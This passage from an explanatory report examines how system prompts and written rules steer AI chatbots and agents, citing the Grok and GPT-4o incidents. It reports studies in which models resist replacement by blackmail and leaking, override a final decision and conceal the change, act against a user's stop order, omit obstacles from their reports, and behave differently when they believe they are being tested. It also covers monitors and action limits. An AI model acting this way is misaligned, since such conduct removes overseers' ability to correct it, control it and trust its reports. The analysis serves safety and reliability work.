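*ARDena* (Borozan and Matijević, 2026) describes an animated character whose whole task an operator can replace during a conversation, whereas the sales agent kept the same task while its instructions changed from stage to stage. The character's prompt has two layers. The static layer contains the character's identity, style and general limits, along with facts about the user. The scenario layer contains the current goal and rules, such as those of an arithmetic lesson.

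A program rebuilds the prompt from both layers and the conversation history at every turn, so a new scenario can take effect at the next reply. The system can also choose the scenario by recognising the user's face. If a second pupil sits down in front of the camera, the program can load that pupil's lesson without a restart.

Over 305 turns, the character took an average of 2.86 seconds to start replying, and 12.8 per cent of replies took more than 4 seconds. It used a model that works directly with speech and ran on an ordinary laptop over a wireless connection.

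Borozan and Matijević ran four scenarios (arithmetic, Croatian nouns, joint storytelling and free conversation) and describe the agent's behaviour in each as correct. They did not measure how reliably a scenario controls the model, and they give no number of runs or failure rate. Even if each scenario failed a quarter of the time, trying each one once would produce four successes about a third of the time.

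They also report no test in which the scenario changed partway through a conversation. Such a change may be harder than a fresh start because the prompt history still contains the old lesson. The robot models often failed after a mid-task switch, which is a good reason to test mid-conversation switches too, even though a talking character is very different from a robot arm.

### Sixteen hours of extra instructions for Grok

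A public chatbot adds the same standing instructions to every user's messages, so a single edit can change millions of conversations at once. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention its account on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI explained the episode in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added a set of outdated instructions to its prompt. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the replies off. xAI then tested the instructions by removing parts of them, and blamed three lines:

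- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and not repeat what the post had said.

Although none of these lines is a request for hate speech, xAI says they led Grok to prioritize an engaging reply over its other values and to match whatever came earlier in the thread, including hate speech. The edit's effect therefore depended on who was writing to Grok, and a test with polite posts could easily have missed it.

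xAI's published prompts make the cause less certain. Over the 4 July weekend, the company had publicly instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as the fact-checking site PolitiFact reports. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce excerpts from the prompt's history, which show that xAI deleted this line on 9 July. The similar line that xAI blamed never appeared in the published history, as the software developer Simon Willison found.

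Two instructions about political correctness were active on 8 July, one public and one hidden, and xAI removed both. xAI says it then simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the replies and confirmed that the problem was gone. This is good evidence that the instructions were at fault, since the underlying model stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about which instruction was responsible, because xAI did not publish its test results. The hidden lines seem the more likely cause, because they went live the night before and because xAI restored a public line allowing politically incorrect answers on 12 July, apparently without a repeat of the 8 July replies.

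The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic test of the public prompts. Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions using the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. By 11 July, the prompts had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

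The posts about "MechaHitler" stayed on the web after the instructions were deleted. Days later, users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet and found the meme. xAI responded with more prompt edits, and Willison points to a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis. A bad edit can keep affecting a chatbot with web search after the edit is removed, because the chatbot can find its old output online.

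### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI edited a prompt to counter the effects of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

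OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it edited the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The prompt edit took effect faster than the rollback but didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than changes in post-training. OpenAI never published how much flattery remained between the edit and the rollback, so the size of the edit's effect is unknown.

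For GPT-5, OpenAI measured flattery and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a test where lower is better, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145. In early tests with real users, flattery was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying users. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

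### Removing a cause or working against it

In the notation of the opening section, Grok's fault was in P, the program that builds the prompt, and GPT-4o's was mainly in F, the model. xAI could delete the harmful text and return to the earlier prompt. OpenAI could only add or change text to counter a tendency that was still in the weights, and a new sentence may work in some conversations but not in others.

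Training may not have been the only cause in the GPT-4o case. Willison (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying that the company launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. A leaked copy of that message told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences over the conversation, much as Grok's instructions told it to reflect a post's tone. OpenAI's later account doesn't list this wording among the causes. If the wording did contribute, the Sunday-night edit removed one cause and reduced the effects of the others.

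An operator can test whether a fault comes from the new prompt or the new model by running the same conversations through the old and new prompts on both the old and new models. If the fault appears with the new prompt on both models, deleting the edit should fix it. If it appears on the new model with both prompts, a prompt edit is at best a temporary fix. The fault may also appear only when the new prompt and new model are combined, in which case reverting either one would help.

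### Testing an edit before everyone receives it

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. People tend to like flattery, so the users' approval was a poor safeguard against it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process and went ahead with the release.

A test that targets the right behaviour can still miss a rare failure. Suppose an edit causes a harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 50,000 times a week. Releasing the edit to 1 per cent of users first would reduce that to about 500, which is enough for a monitoring team to find.

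Grok's case shows that the test also has to use the complete prompt the model receives, because another program may add text to the approved version. The test should include long and hostile threads too, because the lines blamed for Grok's behavior were instructions to match what it was reading. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts.

### Records and permission

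A reliable record would contain the complete prompt, the model version and the time of each change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not for their most advanced systems. Published versions can be incomplete. Anthropic's omitted the descriptions of the model's tools, and xAI's never contained the lines that the company blamed in July. Willison suggests that xAI update its public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

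Changes in a chatbot's behavior are hard to explain without a record of edits to its prompt. In October 2025, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested how far Grok 4 would validate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. On the web, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The average through the developer interface was 24.8 both times, so the cause was probably a change to the web version's configuration. xAI had documented no such change, so outsiders can't tell whether someone had edited the prompt.

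xAI had trouble controlling who edited Grok's prompt before July. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reports, and xAI reversed the edit after users noticed it in the visible prompt. In May, an unauthorised edit led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

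xAI then promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to the news site IT-Online. These measures did not prevent the July incident. The instructions came in through code outside the published prompt, and by xAI's account it noticed the bad replies only the next morning and switched Grok off that afternoon. Permission rules therefore have to cover every program that can add text to the prompt. After July, xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the system and added monitoring and checks before release.

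OpenAI added tests for flattery and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the numerical results looked good. It also planned a testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce subtle updates. In its list of changes, OpenAI didn't specify who may edit the live prompt or what tests an edit must pass. Anthropic's rules are more specific. After an instruction to keep a coding agent's answers short had passed weeks of tests and still lowered quality, Anthropic promised in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* to test every change to that agent's system prompt broadly and release risky changes gradually.

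Strict review could have delayed OpenAI's Sunday-night edit while the flattery continued. An emergency rule could let staff on duty immediately restore an earlier prompt that had already passed its tests with the current model. New prompt text would still need a second person's approval and a short test, because an urgent correction reaches as many people as the fault it is meant to fix.

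## Written rules for autonomous agents: rewording, prohibitions and long runs

Grok posted its replies publicly, so anyone could see that something had gone wrong. An office agent may work through files and email unmonitored for hours, so its operator depends on rules written into the prompt beforehand.

### One permission in three wordings

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten language models access to the records of four invented public services, including a city's budget proposals and a college's course catalogue. Most prompts left the agent to choose its own work, and the shortest was "Do what you want." Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

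The first experiment tested rewording in 80 runs, with two models in an almost empty folder. Four new sentences with the same meanings replaced two of the original prompts. The models kept most of their habits, such as how much they explored, but one habit changed sharply. Under the original prompts, one model probed the limits of its environment in 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run, for example by trying to list folders above its own. After the rewording, it did so in 0.1 turns per run or fewer.

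The starkest result came when they extended the test to all four services, for 320 runs in total. In 60 per cent of runs with the prompt "Do what you want.", Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model working in the college's files, wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. Rewording the prompt as "Do whatever you would like to do." or "It is entirely up to you what you do." changed that share to 0 per cent in one case and 100 per cent in the other.

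Each rewording had only ten runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. If both sentences had the same effect, a split of none of the ten runs against all ten would occur about once in 92,000 experiments. It is less clear how much the agent's behavior changed. A program detected the requests by matching phrases in the agent's reasoning, and the agent could not actually ask anyone a question. The agent wrote useful files in five of ten runs with one sentence and in none with the other, but the study makes so many comparisons that this gap could be due to chance.

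Another apparent effect of wording disappeared when Kozachek and Srivastava reran the original prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had produced a file or set itself a task in 53 per cent of runs with the original prompt in the city's files, and in 80 to 100 per cent with two rewordings. In the rerun, the share for the original prompt was 100 per cent. An operator who tests a new wording therefore needs to rerun the old one at the same time. At about five cents per run in this study, comparing five wordings with 20 runs each would cost $5.

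Edits that changed the meaning varied in their effect. The instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" barely changed the agents' behaviour. An explicit request to summarise the files raised the share of runs that produced something from 18.7 to 86 per cent. But the share of runs in which the agent read the service's records fell from 97 to 50 per cent, so many agents summarised files they hadn't opened.

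### A narrower decision

Qwen2.5-7B was much steadier in *MARS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), where it helped choose which parts of a long conversation an assistant should see. One of its decisions was whether a new message continued the current topic or started another. On 150 saved moments, it made the same decision 90 per cent of the time when the prompt was paraphrased and 96 per cent of the time when the prompt's instructions were reordered. Replacing Qwen with a Mistral model of similar size changed more decisions, with 82.7 per cent staying the same.

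With only two options, some agreement happens by chance. Two controllers that each chose "same topic" at random in 90 per cent of cases would agree 82 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also switched off random variation in the model's answers, and a program replaced invalid answers with permitted ones and treated revisions as a continuation of the topic. The test was therefore easier than an open-ended run. Even so, the paraphrase changed 15 of the 150 decisions, which would be too many for a rule about payments.

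### How far the mathematics goes

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Inside a model, each layer represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. Suppose one wording gives h₀ and another gives h₁. If the two are close, the change in the log probability of the next token y is approximately

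log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀).

The gradient g measures how strongly the log probability responds to each number in h. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then limits the size of the change:

|g · (h₁ − h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

The limit is low only if the model responds weakly or represents the two wordings in nearly the same way. Liu and Chu found that an image classifier's representations of pictures of the same kind moved closer together in its middle layers, but in Llama 3.2 3B the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but not enough to keep the limit from rising. When they made the two representations identical at one layer, the sensitivity fell, so the distance seems to be part of the cause.

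However, this is only an upper limit. If the difference between the two representations is at right angles to the gradient, the log probability hardly changes, no matter how far apart they are. The approximation also assumes a small distance, and 70 may be too large. Liu and Chu tested models with at most 4 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Their formula covers one token, whereas an agent may write thousands. An operator can't use the formula to predict which rewording of a rule will cause trouble.

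The narrow decision may have held up better because its options were further apart in probability. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, their log probabilities differ by 0.08, and a tiny shift reverses the choice. At 0.99 and 0.01, the difference is 4.6, so reversing the choice takes a much larger shift. "Do what you want" may leave many actions almost equally likely, while most messages clearly do or don't continue a topic. This is a conjecture, since neither team measured these differences.

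A paraphrase can also change the emphasis. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, from tests on small models, that wording shifts judgments in a particular direction depending on what it emphasizes. "It is entirely up to you" stresses the decision more than "whatever you would like" does, and a similar difference in emphasis changed prices in the pricing experiments.

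### What a prohibition leaves behind

In 2025, Anthropic tested explicit prohibitions on Claude Opus 4, which acted as an email agent in a simulated company. The prompt made serving American interests the agent's primary goal. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal and would replace the agent the same day. Anthropic designed the scenario so that harmful conduct looked like the only way to protect the goal.

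It then added three rules to the prompt: not to endanger people, not to use private affairs as leverage, and not to disclose confidential information outside the company.

| Behaviour | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 96% | 37% |
| Leaking confidential documents | 96% | 75% |

The rules cut blackmail by about three-fifths but leaks by only about a fifth. The rules described the unwanted behaviour almost exactly, so vague wording can't explain the cases that remained. In control runs with neither a conflict nor a threat, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone and only one run of one model leaked anything, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary office agent would do these things.

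An agent's goal may affect its behaviour more than a prohibition does. In a version with no threat of replacement, Opus 4 leaked documents in 84 per cent of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2 per cent when it was to put ethical principles first. Anthropic also changed the company's plans to oppose each goal, so the wording of the goal was not the only difference. Still, an operator whose agent breaks a rule should examine its goal before adding another rule.

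OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, these November 2026 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions but did not eliminate them. The instructions work only when they are in the prompt, so a company that runs the same model in its own software would have to write and test its own version.

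*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models in a simulated AI laboratory. The agent had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had told it the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an unauthorised change once in 20 runs. The other ten models never concealed one in 200 runs, but in about a third of those runs they blocked or altered the experiment without permission and told the team.

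These results are only loosely comparable with those from 2025. They measure how often models overrode an order, not how much the order restrained them. Lynch and colleagues also searched for situations that produced failures and tuned this one mainly on two of the models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the situations in which it fails.

### Rules that conflict, pile up or fade

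The simulated email agent's instructions conflicted. Its prompt labelled one goal as primary but didn't specify whether the three prohibitions outranked it. An operator who wants a prohibition to come first could add "Follow these rules even if you cannot reach the goal", but would need to test that addition separately.

Conflicts can also arise during a run. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was helping a founder close a company and found signs of fraud. The founder told it to stop taking actions, but it later warned the investors. Many people would approve of the warning, but the founder's order had failed to stop the agent.

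A message meant as guidance can also displace the original task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated such messages as new goals, and Astra handles them better. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a launch brief of exactly three paragraphs and later moves the launch from 12 to 19 May. The assistant has to change the date but keep to three paragraphs.

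Long sessions make this harder, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a session reaches that limit, the surrounding program may replace the earlier conversation with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, and has given Astra notes that persist in Codex and a way to search the earlier text. A rule in the system prompt is safer than one a user mentions in the second hour, because the program sends the system prompt again with every call.

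Older models did badly when Wang and colleagues tested them on 108 conversations in which an assistant had to follow earlier instructions or stay consistent with its own statements. GPT-4o, which received the full history, passed 28. Wang and colleagues' own system, which saves money by selecting what the model sees and which model answers, passed 14. It may have done worse because it left out the relevant instruction or used a weaker model.

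More rules also give a model more chances to break one. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows all of them 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent of the time. With 50 rules, the figure is 36 per cent.

However, a longer prompt does not always cause overload. In Wanjiku and colleagues' sales calls, GPT-5.1 made fewer step errors with the long prompt than with the short one.

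### A small chance, many times over

Even a very reliable rule can fail in a long run. If the chance of a breach at each step is p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In Alpha Arena, Claude kept to its trading plan through 443 decisions. If each decision had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaching the plan, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁴³ ≈ 36 per cent. The table also gives this chance for 50 steps, the length of Kozachek and Srivastava's runs, and for 10,000 steps, about the number of decisions each model made in a season of Alpha Arena.

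| Chance of a breach per step | 50 steps | 443 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 36% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

To keep the risk below 1 per cent over 443 steps, the agent could break the rule at most once in about 44,000 steps.

Testing for such low rates takes a long time. Suppose an agent completes n trials without a breach. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

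(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

An operator would therefore need about 3,000 clean steps to show that the breach rate is below 0.1 per cent, and about 132,000 to show that it is below one in 44,000. Claude's 443 clean decisions show only that its rate is below about 0.7 per cent per decision. If the rate were that high, 95 per cent of runs of the same length would contain a breach, so a single clean run is weak evidence that the next one will be clean.

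In Lynch and colleagues' experiment, ten models never concealed a change in 20 runs each. For any one of them, this shows only that its rate of concealment is probably below 14 per cent per run. Pooling all 200 runs would lower that limit to 1.5 per cent, but only if all ten had the same rate, which can't be assumed of different models.

### When the steps are not independent

These formulas assume that each step has the same chance of a breach, whatever happened before. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites evidence that models make more mistakes when their earlier answers contain errors. If the chance of a breach rose from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent halfway through the 443 steps, the risk for the whole run would rise from 36 to 49 per cent.

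Breaches may also cluster in certain situations, which would make bad runs rarer but much worse. Suppose nine runs in ten carry no risk, and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance of a breach at every step. The average is still 0.1 per cent per step, but only about 10 per cent of runs would contain a breach, and those runs would contain four or five on average.

Clustering also weakens the 3/n rule, because clean trials in easy situations don't show how the model behaves in hard ones. In Anthropic's control scenario, Opus 4 never blackmailed anyone, and 100 such runs would put the upper limit on the blackmail rate at 3 per cent. With the conflict and the threat added, the rate was 96 per cent.

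A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use if it detects that it is being tested. When Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation before acting, it blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs in which it stated that it was, and in 55.1 per cent of those in which it stated that the situation was real.

Asking a model what it would do does not replace testing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out when run as agents.

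### Do newer models make this obsolete?

Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, and newer ones follow instructions better. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at staying within what users have authorised.

Halving the error rate helps less if agents also work for longer. Reducing the chance of a breach at each step from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent lowers the risk of at least one breach over 443 steps from 36 to 20 per cent, but doubling the number of steps raises it back to 36 per cent. Progress is also uneven, as the omissions in GPT-6.2 show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

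A more capable agent does more, so it has more chances to make mistakes. When Kozachek and Srivastava asked the agents to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one pending decision in 87 per cent of runs, far more often than any other model. In 35 per cent of runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The other nine models never did, and most of them wrote almost nothing.

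Some of the improvement comes from training, which operators can't control. When Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to its safety training, harmful behaviour by agents fell substantially, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. Training directly on the test scenarios also suppressed the behaviour, but Anthropic warns that the effect may not carry over to new situations.

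### Limits outside the model

A rule in the prompt changes which actions the model is likely to choose. To restrict which actions are carried out, the surrounding program checks each request against a list of permitted actions and refuses any that isn't on it, whatever the model has written.

Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had seven permitted actions: listing, reading, writing and extending files, creating folders, running restricted Python code and finishing. None of these sends an email, so no wording of the prompt could have led an agent to email a file to an outsider. In 32 per cent of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but none of the seven actions let it ask for one.

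In Anthropic's two scenarios, a program could more easily enforce the rule against leaking than the rule against blackmail. Leaking the documents meant sending them to another company, so a program that permits only approved recipients would block the message every time. With the written rule, the leaking rate was still 75 per cent. The blackmail message went to a colleague, so it would pass the same check. To stop it, the program would have to classify the message by its content. The written rule had worked better against blackmail than against leaking.

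A second model can read messages for their meaning. If it caught 99 of every 100 breaches, a rate of 0.1 per cent per step would fall to 0.001 per cent, and the risk over 443 steps would fall from 36 to 0.4 per cent. This assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every kind of breach, but one built on a similar model may miss the same cases that the agent got wrong. The monitor also has to read everything the agent does, and OpenAI accepts the significant amount of computation this takes to monitor Astra.

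A limit also has to cover every way the agent could get the same result. In the simulated laboratory, the project lead restricted the agent's permission to post in a discussion channel, but the agent could still alter the experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so, and in one run it admitted the change only when the lead asked direct questions before release. A program that compared the files in use with the approved files could have found the change without relying on the agent's honesty.

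The program can wait for a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can undo. Approval may take minutes, which is acceptable for a payment or a message to a customer. But a heater or a moving robot needs a numerical limit that a program can check in milliseconds.
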